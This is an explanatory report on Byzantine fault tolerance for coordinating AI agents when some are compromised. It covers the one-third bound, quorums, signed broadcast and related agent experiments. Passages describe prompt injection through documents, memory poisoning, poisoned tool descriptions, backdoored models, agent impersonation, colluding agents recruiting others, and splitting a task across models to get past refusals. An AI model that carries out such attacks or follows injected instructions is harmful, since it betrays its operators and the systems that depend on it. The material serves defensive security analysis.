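# Byzantine-robust coordination of AI agents when some participants are compromised

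## Compromised participants and the promises a protocol makes

Byzantine fault tolerance is the study of how a group of computers can reach a common decision when some of them malfunction or send false information. It grew out of a NASA-sponsored project at the research institute SRI International in the late 1970s to get reliable service from several general-purpose computers even when some were faulty. Some aircraft control systems and blockchains now use it. Its central theorems show that, under stated conditions, the faulty computers cannot make the others disagree with one another or reach a forbidden decision, whatever the faulty ones do. Researchers have recently begun to ask how much of this applies to groups of AI agents, which read and act on free text and, unlike flight computers, can be persuaded by it.

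Suppose a company lets seven AI agents decide whether to release a new version of its software. Each agent reads the changed code, runs tests, and votes to approve or reject. An attacker may control up to two of the agents, and nobody in the group knows which ones, if any, are compromised. In the usual notation, n = 7 is the number of participants, and f = 2 is the largest number of compromised participants the designers set out to withstand. In this example, agents 1 to 5 are honest and agents 6 and 7 are compromised.

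*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system built on a language model that perceives its environment, keeps state between exchanges, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. In this report, a message is any data that one agent sends to another, from a single vote to a page of argument. A round is one step of the exchange, in which every agent sends messages, receives what the others sent, and works out what to do next. A protocol is the set of rules that determines what each agent sends in each round, given what it has received so far, and when it stops and decides.

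The obvious protocol has one round. Each agent sends its vote to the six others, counts the seven votes, and goes with the majority. Suppose the honest agents split three to two for approval. Agents 6 and 7 both send "approve" to agent 1, which counts five to two for approval and starts the release. They both send "reject" to agent 2, which counts four to three against and blocks it. Agents 1 and 2 both followed the rules but reached opposite decisions. Researchers use the term equivocation for sending different messages to different recipients while claiming they are the same.

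The problem is usually presented as a military story, from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Divisions of an army are camped around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, but some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the algorithm, while traitors "may do anything they wish". The algorithm should ensure that all loyal generals adopt the same plan and that a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. Lamport later explained that he used the story to draw attention to a problem he thought important.

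### What counts as compromised

In *The power of the adversary*, Abraham (2019) describes four levels of corruption, each of which includes the one before. A passively corrupted participant follows the protocol exactly, but the attacker can read everything it sees. A crashed participant permanently stops sending and receiving messages, possibly partway through a batch. With omission corruption, the attacker can choose which messages to or from the participant to drop, and the participant does not notice. A Byzantine participant is under the attacker's full control and can take any action. From here on, "compromised" means Byzantine.

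If agent 6 can only crash, the other agents can conclude that any vote they receive from it is its real vote and that it sent the same vote to everyone it reached. They can conclude neither if agent 6 is Byzantine, and it may also behave correctly for a month and lie once. Since a Byzantine agent can also crash, a protocol that withstands two Byzantine agents also withstands two crashed ones, though it usually needs more participants or messages than a protocol that handles only crashes.

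The definition of Byzantine does not depend on intent. The 1982 paper opens with malfunctioning components that send conflicting information to different parts of a system, and an agent that does this because of a software bug is as Byzantine as one controlled by an attacker. But an agent that follows the protocol counts as honest even when it makes a mistake, such as when agent 3 overlooks a flaw in the code and sends the same sincere "approve" to everyone. A later section discusses this gap.

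*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational ones. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when it is against their interest. Rational ones deviate if and only if doing so raises their net benefit, under a utility function that the designer knows. Rational participants need separate treatment because every participant may have the same reason to cheat, so the bound f would make no sense if they counted as Byzantine. Suppose each of the seven agents answers to an owner who pays for its computing time, and running the full test suite is expensive. All seven may skip it and copy one another's votes. A protocol built for f = 2 doesn't protect against that, so Aiyer and colleagues propose arranging costs and penalties to make following the protocol in a rational participant's interest.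 They still class participants that collude, or that pursue an unknown goal, as Byzantine.

Security analysts also assume that the compromised participants work together. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual worst case as one very powerful adversary controlling all of them. Abraham distinguishes adversaries by when they choose their victims. A static adversary picks them before the protocol starts. An adaptive adversary watches first, and might wait to see which agent is assigned to summarise the debate before taking over that one. A mobile adversary can also release a participant and move on to another, so over a week it might control five of the seven agents at some point, though never more than two at once. A proof of security against a static adversary may not cover either of the others.

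### How an AI agent comes to be compromised

An attacker typically has to break into an ordinary server, but may only need to leave text where an agent will read it. Language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence buried in a code comment or a web page can work as a command. This attack is known as prompt injection. Chu describes an agent that retrieves a document during a routine search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session, with no visible anomaly in either session. MINJA, another attack in Chu's survey, plants false memories using only ordinary queries to the agent, and it succeeded in planting them 98.2 percent of the time.

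Attackers can also compromise an agent through its tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced, and read each tool's description when they use it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list several ways to abuse this arrangement: hidden instructions in the description, a malicious tool whose name and description imitate a legitimate one, and a server that gains a connection legitimately and then replaces its tools. An attacker may also have planted a backdoor in the model itself that stays inactive until a trigger appears. Testing provably cannot detect some backdoors of this type.

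An attacker may also join the system as a participant. In Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google and partners that lets agents from different vendors communicate, agents find one another through "agent cards" that describe who they are. Systems tend to treat these cards as trusted data, so an attacker can use them to impersonate another agent or to smuggle in instructions.

In the theory, all these routes are equivalent, because a Byzantine participant may do anything regardless of how it was compromised. But f counts compromised participants rather than break-ins, so a single poisoned tool that all seven agents use could exceed the bound.

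### Agreement, validity, safety and liveness

Agreement means that no two honest participants decide differently. It is the only property that fails in the one-round vote above. Every honest agent reaches a decision, and the honest agents had no shared opinion that their decisions had to match, but one releases the software while another blocks it.

A protocol can achieve agreement simply by having everyone always approve. Validity rules this out by tying the decision to the participants' inputs. There are several versions, and the one used here requires that if all honest participants start with the same input, that input is the decision. Suppose agents 1 to 5 are honest and all start with "reject", but the protocol lets agent 6, this week's chair, announce the result. Agent 6 is compromised and announces approval to everyone, and everyone accepts it. The honest agents all finish with the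 same decision, but it violates validity because they all started with "reject".

Validity does not guarantee a good decision. Lamport and colleagues admitted that their second goal, avoiding a bad plan, was hard to formalise because it required defining a bad plan, which they did not try to do. Instead, they proposed combining opinions by a robust method, such as a majority vote, and argued that a few traitors can swing the result only when the loyal generals are almost equally divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable for a battle plan but less reassuring for the software release. If the honest agents split three to two for rejection, agents 6 and 7 can turn the result into four to three for approval without any equivocation. If the new version contains a back door, approving it is wrong even though the honest agents were closely divided.

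Agreement and validity fit into the broader classes of safety and liveness properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a safety property as one under which some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property as one under which some "good thing" eventually does. Formally, it treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. If an execution violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. For a liveness property, any finite beginning of an execution can still be continued so that the property holds. The paper proves that every property in this sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a designer who has dealt with both parts has dealt with the whole property.

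Agreement and validity are both safety properties because a violation happens at a definite moment, when honest agents make conflicting decisions or one decides against the input they all shared. The company might require other safety properties, such as that no release goes live before the vote has closed. Suppose a script ships the software a minute early, and the honest agents, who all favoured approval from the start, then approve it. That safety property has failed, but agreement, validity and liveness all hold.

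If a protocol waits for all seven votes and agents 6 and 7 stay silent, liveness fails but safety holds, because no agent ever decides and so none decides wrongly. A tester can prove from a log that a protocol broke safety, but a log with no decision yet doesn't prove that it broke liveness, since a decision could still come later. Adding a deadline ("a decision within ten minutes") turns the requirement into a safety property, but meeting it then depends on how fast messages travel.

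### What "provably secure" means

Here, a protocol is provably secure if there is a theorem that a stated property holds in every execution, for any set of at most f compromised participants, any joint strategy they could carry out, and any network behaviour that the timing assumption allows. For protocols that use random choices or cryptography, the theorem usually covers all but a negligible fraction of executions, because an attacker might guess a key.

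This differs in kind from the usual evidence for an AI system's defence, which is a list of attacks that it stopped. Aiyer and colleagues argue that such a list is not enough because participants can develop "arbitrarily subtle tactics" that the protocol's creator never thought to try. Intuitive arguments are not much more reliable. Lamport and colleagues gave a short, convincing argument that three generals cannot cope with one traitor, then warned the reader to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning" because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results.

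However, the theorem is conditional. In networks with unpredictable delays, a protocol can guarantee safety always and liveness eventually if and only if fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine (Roughgarden, 2021). A group of seven agents can therefore have this guarantee with two compromised agents, but not with three. With three, the group may still decide correctly on most days if the attacker is clumsy or idle.

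Five assumptions recur in nearly all of these theorems.

1. A bound on the number of compromised participants. At most f are compromised, at any one time or over the whole run depending on the theorem. The bound has to come from outside, because nothing the agents say to each other can confirm it.
2. Known identities. There is a definite list of members, and each counts once. Otherwise an attacker can create as many participants as it needs. Aiyer and colleagues relied on a trusted authority to admit members, such as a university that ties each identity to a student in a dormitory, and they gave this as their justification for assuming a bound at all.
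3. Authenticated links. In the 1982 paper's basic model, every message arrives as sent and the receiver knows who sent it. Agent 6 can lie about its own vote but cannot alter agent 2's vote on its way to agent 4.
4. Timing. The same model assumes that a participant can detect the absence of a message, which in practice means knowing the longest possible delay. Without such a limit nobody can tell a silent agent from a slow one. Weaker versions assume that delays become bounded only after some unknown moment.
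5. Honest participants do what the protocol says. They send what it prescribes, to whom it prescribes, and decide when it tells them to.

The fifth assumption hardly needed stating for ordinary software, because the program is the protocol and a correct copy runs the same way every time. A language model's protocol may be a paragraph of instructions in its prompt, and everything else the model reads can also affect its behavior, including messages from agents 6 and 7. A traitor's message may therefore lead the model to depart from the rules, whereas a loyal general's algorithm would just count the message as an input.

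### Why the question is live for AI agents

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues released their research agenda in May 2025 and have since expanded it. They count Byzantine fault tolerance among the foundations of distributed security, but they argue that its threat models don't cover autonomous agents, especially those that communicate in free-form natural language. They add that colluding agents can recruit others by attacking them or persuading them to cooperate. The attacker may then be "an expanding coalition", whereas the theorems assume a fixed bound f on the number of compromised participants.

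They claim more broadly that security does not compose, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. The clearest evidence they cite is a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, who tried to generate vulnerable code with Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model stripped of its safeguards. Either model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. When the attacker split the task and gave each model the part it could and would do, the success rate was 43 percent. Both models are old, and the experiment involved no voting, so it does not bear directly on agreement protocols. But it does undermine the practice of certifying agents one at a time and assuming that the group is safe.

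The most recent overview, *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), covers 197 works and distinguishes four positions from which an attacker can act: controlling content or services outside the system, acting through an authorised user's interface, controlling one or more member agents, or controlling shared infrastructure such as the coordinator or the memory store. The Byzantine model describes the member position well. It covers outside content only once that content has compromised an agent, which then counts towards f. The model fits shared infrastructure worst. If all seven agents exchange votes through one coordinator, an attacker who controls it can rewrite honest votes in transit without compromising any member, unless the agents can detect the change.

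Yang and colleagues also argue that interaction between agents does not necessarily cause the failures seen in a group. They audited 44 works whose main purpose is evaluation. In 21 of them, a comparison with a single agent would have shown whether interaction made the attack worse, but only six of the 21 made that comparison. An unknown share of the multi-agent insecurity reported in the literature may therefore be the ordinary weakness of a single model.

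The audit found a second gap, which concerns the assumption of known identities. Yang and colleagues argue that a claim to tolerate some fraction of malicious agents is incomplete without admission rules that define who counts as a participant and how agents created by other agents inherit trust. Suppose an attacker controls two of seven agents, including agent 6. If agent 6 may start three helpers and each helper gets a vote, the attacker then has five of ten votes. Of the 44 evaluations, 42 kept membership fixed, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents under a single administrator.

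## Why fewer than one third may be compromised

Even when a group has a fixed list of members, there is an exact limit on how many of them may be compromised. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved this limit in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) for a network in which every participant can reach every other directly, messages arrive within a known time, and messages are unsigned. In that setting, a protocol can guarantee agreement and validity among n participants, up to f of them compromised, if and only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Four, five or six participants can therefore withstand one compromised member, and seven can withstand two.

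Lamport recalls in a later note that before Pease and colleagues published their result, people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. The SRI team had made a similar mistake in the early design of SIFT, its fault-tolerant computer for aircraft control, by expecting simple majority voting to be enough. A majority does suffice if a faulty machine gives everyone the same wrong answer, but additional participants are needed because it may give different answers to different participants.

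### Three participants and one traitor

Suppose agents A, B and C must decide on a release, and C is compromised. C tells A "approve" and tells B "reject". B then truthfully tells A that C said "reject". A can conclude that B or C is lying, but A would have received the same messages if C had honestly sent "approve" to both and B had lied about C's message. A therefore cannot tell which of the two is framing the other, as Roughgarden explains.

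This covers only one exchange of notes, but Fischer, Lynch and Merritt proved in 1985 that no protocol can guarantee catching the liar, even with a hundred rounds of cross-examination. *Byzantine Agreement is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019), a post on the distributed computing research blog Decentralized Thoughts, presents the proof as three "worlds".

We can take any protocol for three agents and make two copies of each agent's program. Copies A, B and C start with the input "approve", and copies A′, B′ and C′ start with "reject". We connect the six in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′. Each program is still connected to one copy of each of the other two. C, for instance, is connected to B and A′, so nothing it receives reveals that it is not in an ordinary group of three. All six then run for as many rounds as the protocol needs.

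Any two neighbours in this ring receive the same messages as two honest agents in a three-agent system whose third agent is compromised and simulates the other four programs. Three such pairs are enough for the proof.

| World | Honest agents and their inputs | What the compromised agent does | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C, both "approve" | A sends B the messages of copy A, and sends C the messages of copy A′ | By validity, B and C approve |
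| 2 | A and B, both "reject" | C sends A the messages of copy C, and sends B the messages of copy C′ | By validity, A and B reject |
| 3 | C "approve", A "reject" | B sends C the messages of copy B, and sends A the messages of copy B′ | C approves, as in world 1; A rejects, as in world 2 |

In world 3, agent C has the same input and receives the same messages as in world 1, so it must make the same decision. Likewise, agent A must make the same decision in world 3 as in world 2. The two honest agents therefore disagree in world 3, unless the protocol breaks validity in world 1 or world 2. This reasoning does not depend on the protocol's details, so every protocol for three agents fails in at least one of the three worlds.

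To do this, the attacker only needs to run copies of the honest agents' software with invented inputs, which is easy if the agents use a publicly available model. Digital signatures change the limit because the attacker can't sign messages as the agents it imitates.

Random choices do not help much. Three of the ways a protocol that flips coins can fail are that C does not approve in world 1, A does not reject in world 2, and A and C disagree in world 3. The probabilities of these failures add up to at least 1, because the third happens whenever neither of the first two does. At least one of them is therefore a third or more. Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader Agreement with ≤ 1/3 Error is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2021) gives this stronger result and extends it to an easier task in which an honest agent may also answer "undecided". Even then, no protocol for three agents can keep the chance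 of failure below a third against every attack.

### From three agents to any number

No protocol for six agents can withstand two compromised ones, because three agents could use it to withstand one, which is impossible. Each of the three would run two of the six programs internally, give both programs its own input, and adopt whatever they decide. If one of the three agents were compromised, at most two of the six programs would misbehave, which is as many as the protocol would have to tolerate.

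The same argument works whenever n ≤ 3f, because the agents fit into three blocks of at most f members each. It stops working at n = 3f + 1. With seven agents and f = 2, for example, three blocks of two hold only six agents, so one block would need a third member. That block could then contain more compromised agents than the protocol is designed to tolerate.

Asking for less precision doesn't remove the limit either. Lamport and colleagues showed that if three generals could agree to attack within ten minutes of one another, they could also reach exact agreement by using an attack time of 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". Exact agreement is impossible for three generals when one may be a traitor, so this approximate agreement is impossible too.

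### The oral-messages algorithm

Proving the other half of the theorem requires an algorithm that works when n ≥ 3f + 1. The algorithm uses a procedure in which one sender passes a value to everyone else. All honest receivers must end up with the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the one it sent. To hold a vote, the group runs this procedure once for each member, with a different member as sender each time. Every honest agent then has the same list of votes and takes the majority. More than two thirds of the votes come from honest agents, so if the honest agents all vote the same way, their choice wins.

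Lamport and colleagues called their procedure the oral-messages algorithm, because a participant can misreport what it heard. With four agents and f = 1, it takes two rounds. Agent A, the sender, first sends its value to B, C and D. Each of them then tells the other two what A sent it. Finally, each receiver takes the majority of its three values, one directly from A and two relayed. If a message doesn't arrive, the receiver uses a fixed default, here "reject".

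Suppose A is honest and sends "approve", but D is compromised and lies when it relays the vote. The table shows all nine messages.

| Receiver | Round 1: from A | Round 2: from B | Round 2: from C | Round 2: from D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | approve | – | approve | reject | approve |
| C | approve | approve | – | reject | approve |
| D (compromised) | approve | approve | approve | – | – |

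B and C both outvote the lie, but they can't tell whether D lied or A really sent D "reject". The algorithm works without identifying the compromised agent, which in general it cannot do.

Now suppose that A is the compromised agent and sends different values to different receivers.

| Receiver | Round 1: from A | Round 2: from B | Round 2: from C | Round 2: from D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
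| B | approve | – | reject | approve | approve |
| C | reject | approve | – | approve | approve |
| D | approve | approve | reject | – | approve |

Each receiver now holds two approvals and one rejection, so all three record "approve", even C, to which A sent "reject". With only two receivers, each would hold one direct value and one relayed value, and if the two conflicted, there would be no majority.

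For larger f the algorithm is recursive. A compromised relay could tell different agents different things about what it heard, so each receiver passes on its value by acting as the sender in a smaller copy of the algorithm that tolerates f − 1 compromised agents. Suppose there are seven agents and f = 2. If the sender is compromised, at most one of the six receivers is too. Six agents are more than enough to tolerate one compromised agent, so the smaller copies work and every honest receiver ends up with the same six values. If the sender is honest, two of the receivers may be compromised, but the other four relay the true value. Every honest receiver still gets these four values correctly, and they form a majority of the six.

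This requires many messages. One agent's vote takes 6 in the first round, 30 in the second and 120 in the third, for a total of 156. All seven votes take 1,092. Pease and colleagues wrote that they intended their own algorithms only "to demonstrate existence", and left efficient ones for later work.

### Why it takes f + 1 rounds

The algorithm uses two rounds for f = 1 and three for f = 2. Fischer and Lynch (1982) showed in *A lower bound for the time to assure interactive consistency* that no protocol can improve on this in the worst case, because any protocol that withstands f compromised participants has some execution that lasts at least f + 1 rounds. This holds even if the compromised participants can only crash.

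The case f = 1 shows why. Suppose four agents could always decide after one round, even if one of them crashes. They approve if all vote "approve" and reject if all vote "reject". If we switch their votes from "approve" to "reject" one agent at a time, a single agent's switch must change the decision. We call that agent D.

Now consider four runs in which D votes "approve" but may crash while sending, so its vote reaches all three other agents in the first run, two in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth. From each run to the next, only one agent hears something different. The other two hear the same votes and make the same decision, and the third must match them because the agents have to agree. Once D's vote reaches nobody, changing it to "reject" makes no difference. Reversing the steps then delivers "reject" to one agent, then two, then all three, still without changing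 the decision. But D's switch was supposed to change the decision, so one round is not enough.

Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives the general proof for groups of at least f + 2. It calls a state uncommitted if the attacker can still bring about either decision. By crashing at most one agent per round, the attacker can keep the group uncommitted until the end of round f − 1. One more crash then prevents the agents from always deciding safely in round f. The attacker has to crash its agents gradually to cause this delay, because if they all crash in the first round, the argument no longer shows that the run must be long.

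The bound on rounds is less restrictive in practice than it looks. Randomised protocols can finish in a constant expected number of rounds, because long executions are still possible but become exponentially unlikely. *Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Early Stopping, Optimal Resilience and Polynomial Complexity* (Abraham and Dolev, 2015) presents a protocol that finishes sooner when fewer participants are compromised than the f it was built to tolerate. If b of the n participants are actually compromised, it needs the smaller of b + 2 and f + 1 rounds. It works whenever n > 3f, and its message size grows only polynomially. With seven agents and f = 2, it would finish in two rounds when no agent is compromised and in three otherwise.

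### Quorums and their overlap

Many protocols act once enough participants have voted the same way, without relaying every vote through everyone else. A set of participants large enough to decide the outcome is called a quorum. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) was the first study of what quorums require when participants can be Byzantine.

Lecture slides from the University of Washington derive quorum size from two requirements. First, up to f of the n participants may be compromised and stay silent forever, so a protocol can't wait for more than n − f votes. Second, any two quorums must share an honest member, or one could approve a release while the other rejects it. Two quorums of n − f members share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members. Up to f of those may be compromised, so the overlap is certain to include an honest member only if n − 2f > f, which means n ≥ 3f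 + 1. When n = 3f + 1, a quorum has 2f + 1 members and any two overlap in at least f + 1.

For the seven agents with f = 2, a quorum is five votes. Any two quorums share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 agents. At most two of these are compromised, so at least one is honest. An honest agent votes only once, so "approve" and "reject" cannot both collect five votes.

In the one-round majority vote described earlier, agent 1 counted five votes for approval while agent 2 counted four against. Only agents 6 and 7, the compromised pair, were in both counts. If the rule had required five votes, agent 2 could not have blocked the release. With six agents and f = 2, a quorum could have only four members. Two honest agents and the compromised pair could then approve the release while the other two honest agents and the same pair reject it.

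The overlap rule protects safety but does not ensure that any option reaches five votes. If the honest agents split three to two and the traitors stay silent, neither side has a quorum, and the protocol needs another step to make progress.

The one-third limit has two separate causes. In a synchronous network, the limit exists because the attacker can imitate honest agents, and signatures remove it by preventing this. When delays are unpredictable, the limit remains even with signatures because the protocol cannot safely wait for every agent.

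### A statement about the worst case

The theorem's guarantee covers the worst case, so it already allows for complete collusion. In the block argument, a single program runs all the compromised members and coordinates their messages. If the company learns that agents 6 and 7 have been secretly planning together, its guarantee for f = 2 still holds. It loses the guarantee only if they win over a third agent.

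A group with a third or more of its agents compromised can still withstand a weak attacker. A report that a system tolerated six bad agents out of seven therefore does not refute the theorem if it measures success only against particular attacks.

Conversely, a group with enough honest members can still fail if it doesn't run a suitable algorithm, because the theorem shows only that one exists. Anand and Pappas (2026) tested this case in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. They asked 15 honest agents in a fully connected group to settle on one integer between 0 and 50. Each agent ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, and was prompted to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. The theorem applies with up to seven compromised agents alongside these 15.

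In one set of ten runs, the honest agents all ended on the same number seven times when no agent was compromised, but only once when two were. The results varied widely between sets, and larger models may do better. The failures do not contradict the theorem, because the agents were prompted to converge but were not running an agreement algorithm.

In the same experiment, when Anand and Pappas added a rule that discarded the most extreme proposals, the agents kept agreeing even beyond the one-third limit. The compromised agents had instructions to push towards the extremes, which the rule removes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade the rule by proposing values within the range of honest agents' proposals.

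### When some agents cannot reach each other

So far we have assumed that every agent can send messages directly to every other. If some links are missing, agreement also depends on the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network into separate parts. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, proved that agreement is possible with f compromised agents if and only if f is less than a third of all agents and less than half the connectivity, so the connectivity must be at least 2f + 1.

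Connectivity of 2f + 1 is enough because it guarantees at least 2f + 1 routes between any two participants with no relay in common. An honest sender sends one copy of its message along each route. The f compromised participants can spoil at most f routes, so at least f + 1 true copies arrive, and the receiver accepts a value only if it arrives by f + 1 independent routes. A compromised participant could also forge the route written on a message. Dolev therefore has each honest relay record which neighbour handed it the message, so that a forged copy always carries the name of at least one compromised participant.

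With only 2f routes, the true and false copies can tie. In Dolev's example, four participants form a ring, with x and y on opposite sides and u and w between them. One compromised participant out of four is within the one-third limit. But if u tells y that x approved and w tells y that x rejected, y can't tell which report is true, because there is no third route from x.

For seven agents and f = 2, the connectivity must be at least five. Each agent therefore needs direct links to at least five of the other six, because removing all of an agent's neighbours isolates it. The company could remove three links by pairing up six of the agents and cutting the link within each pair, but it could not remove two links from the same agent. If all messages instead pass through one coordinator, the connectivity is one, and the group cannot withstand even one compromised participant whose position is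 unknown.

In the oral-messages algorithm, f has to cover failed links as well as faulty agents, because, as Lamport and colleagues point out, a failed line between two processors looks the same as a failure of one of them. Dolev's connectivity condition assumes links that work in both directions. If one agent can read another's output but cannot reply, the network is directed. Tseng and Vaidya (2012), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs*, report that directed networks still require n ≥ 3f + 1 but do not have to meet Dolev's condition.

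## Spoofed identities, conflicting messages and digital signatures

Digital signatures prevent the imitation that causes the one-third limit in networks with known delays. Each agent signs with a secret key, and everyone else has the matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. When agent 2 signs "approve", any agent can verify that the vote came from the holder of agent 2's key and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures stop some ways of passing off false information, but not all.

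### Four kinds of spoofing

Suppose agent 6 wants to sway the vote on the software release. It has four options.

| Kind | What agent 6 does | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Sends a vote in agent 2's name | Authenticated links, or signatures checked against a trusted list of keys |
| Misreporting a peer | Tells agent 4 that agent 2 voted "reject" when it voted "approve" | Signatures that agent 4 can check for itself |
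| Equivocation | Signs "approve" for agent 1 and "reject" for agent 2 | Comparing messages before deciding, or hardware that refuses to sign both |
| Signed falsehood | Signs "the tests passed" when they failed | Evidence from someone other than agent 6 |

Authenticated links don't stop an agent from misreporting another agent's vote. If agents 2 and 6 authenticate their messages to each other with a shared secret, agent 6 can verify that a vote came from agent 2, but it can't prove this to agent 4, because agent 6 also knows the secret and could have written the vote itself. With signatures, agent 6 can only pass on the vote agent 2 signed or withhold it. The signed vote must also name the decision it belongs to, or agent 6 could replay agent 2's approval of last week's release as approval of this week's.

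*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well signatures protect language-model agents that pass a task along a chain, each doing part of the work and delegating the rest. In the protocol, every message carries the sender's signature and a hash of the previous message, a short fingerprint that changes if the message does. Four-agent teams ran 20 tasks, five times each. When a malicious agent rewrote the user's task or edited earlier results, the next agent's checks caught it every time.

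A failed check doesn't show whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is lying about what arrived, so Laws and colleagues blame the pair. But if an agent signs two conflicting messages for the same step, the messages prove that it equivocated. The protocol detects equivocation only after the auditor obtains both messages, and does not prevent it.

An agent that returns a wrong answer under its own valid signature breaks none of these rules. In the undefended system, such answers made the task fail every time the malicious agent handled it. Laws and colleagues gave a language model the signed record in these cases and asked it to identify the malicious agent. It was correct in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the attack. But they told the model that an attack had taken place and that at most one agent was responsible, so the figures don't show how often it would wrongly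 identify an honest agent as malicious after a run without an attack, or how well it would work when agents cover for each other.

A signature proves which key signed a message, but not which agent used the key. Gordon, Katz and colleagues point out in *Authenticated Broadcast with a Partially Compromised Public-Key Infrastructure* that existing broadcast protocols do not distinguish a corrupted participant from an honest one whose key an attacker has stolen. An agent with a leaked key therefore counts toward f, the number of faulty agents the protocol can tolerate, even if it follows every rule. If a language-model agent can read its own key, an attacker may be able to persuade it to reveal the key.

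### Signed broadcast

Dolev and Strong (1983), in *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement*, dealt with equivocation by requiring a message to carry more signatures the later it arrives. Like the oral-messages algorithm, their protocol is a broadcast, in which one known sender, the leader, sends a value to the others. Validity here means that if the leader is honest, all honest agents output its value. The protocol assumes that agents know each other's public keys and that messages arrive in the same round they are sent.

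Decentralized Thoughts (2019) begins with a simpler version that fails. Suppose f = 1. The leader signs its value and sends it to everyone in round 1, and everyone forwards it in round 2. An agent that has seen exactly one value outputs that value. Otherwise it outputs the default, "reject". If the leader signs two values in round 1, forwarding shows both to everyone, so all the other agents reject. But a compromised leader can stay silent in round 1 and send "approve" only to agent 1 in round 2. Agent 1 then approves while the others reject, because no round remains for agent 1 to forward the value.

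In the Dolev–Strong protocol, a message that arrives in round k counts only if it carries exactly k valid signatures from different agents, starting with the leader's. An agent that accepts a new value adds its own signature and sends the longer chain to everyone in the next round. After round f + 1, an agent that has accepted exactly one value decides on it; otherwise, it decides on the default.

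Take the seven agents with f = 2, so three rounds. Agent 6 is the leader, and both it and agent 7 are compromised.

1. In round 1, agent 6 signs "approve" and sends it to everyone. The honest agents accept it and will forward it.
2. In round 2, agents 6 and 7 both sign "reject" and send that chain to agent 1 only. It has two signatures, so agent 1 accepts it.
3. In round 3, agent 1 adds its signature and sends the chain to everyone. It now has three signatures, so the others accept it too.

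All five honest agents hold both values, so they decide on the default. The attackers cannot prevent this by delivering "reject" to agent 1 in round 3, when agent 1 can no longer forward it, because a chain needs three signatures by then and they can produce only two.

The general proof uses the same two cases. If an honest agent accepts a value before the last round, it forwards the value, and every other honest agent accepts it by the next round. If it accepts a value in the last round, the chain has f + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is honest and sent the value to everyone when it signed. In both cases, all honest agents accept the same values. Validity holds because an honest leader signs only one value and nobody can forge its signature on another.

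This argument does not depend on the size of f relative to n, so the protocol works for any number of traitors. If five of the seven agents are compromised, the two honest ones still agree after six rounds.

It also needs fairly few messages. An honest agent forwards at most two values, because two are enough to prove that the leader is faulty. If all seven agents keep to this limit, one broadcast takes at most 84 messages, compared with 156 for the unsigned algorithm with f = 2. In an earlier paper, *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong noted that all previous algorithms needed an exponential number of messages, with or without signatures. They also proved that the lower bound of f + 1 rounds still holds with signatures.

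The rule about lateness is essential. Lamport and colleagues had published a very similar signed protocol in 1982, but according to Decentralized Thoughts they do not seem to state explicitly that a chain must be rejected once its round has passed. The rule also limits who can rely on the result. A chain with two signatures counts if it arrives in round 2 but not in round 3, and an agent cannot prove to an outsider when it arrived. A release manager who was offline during the vote and asks the agents for the result the next morning can trust the answer only if fewer than half of them are compromised.

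### Why a vote still needs an honest majority

Only the leader has an input in a broadcast, but every agent has one in a vote. If all honest agents have the same input, the vote must choose it. Even with signatures, no protocol can guarantee both this and agreement among the honest agents when half of all agents may be compromised.

Suppose there are six agents, of which up to three may be compromised (f = 3). All six are honest, but agents 1 to 3 start with "approve" and agents 4 to 6 with "reject". Agents 1 to 3 can't rule out that the other three are compromised and pretending to have started with "reject". In that case every honest agent would have started with "approve", so agents 1 to 3 must approve to satisfy validity. By the same reasoning agents 4 to 6 must reject, and the honest agents disagree. Signatures don't help because an agent lying about its own starting value would sign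 with its own key.

When n ≥ 2f + 1, agents can solve this problem by broadcasting their votes with the Dolev–Strong protocol and taking the majority. Seven agents can then withstand three traitors instead of two, provided messages arrive on time. Randomised protocols reach the same tolerance faster when f is large. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* presents one that takes 10 rounds on average against an attacker who picks victims in advance, and 16 if the attacker picks them during the run.

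### Counters that prevent equivocation

When message delays are unpredictable, a system that relies on signatures alone still needs 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f compromised ones, because any two quorums must share an honest member. The shared member must be honest only to ensure that it won't cast conflicting votes. If hardware prevents every agent from casting conflicting votes, the quorums can share any member, honest or compromised.

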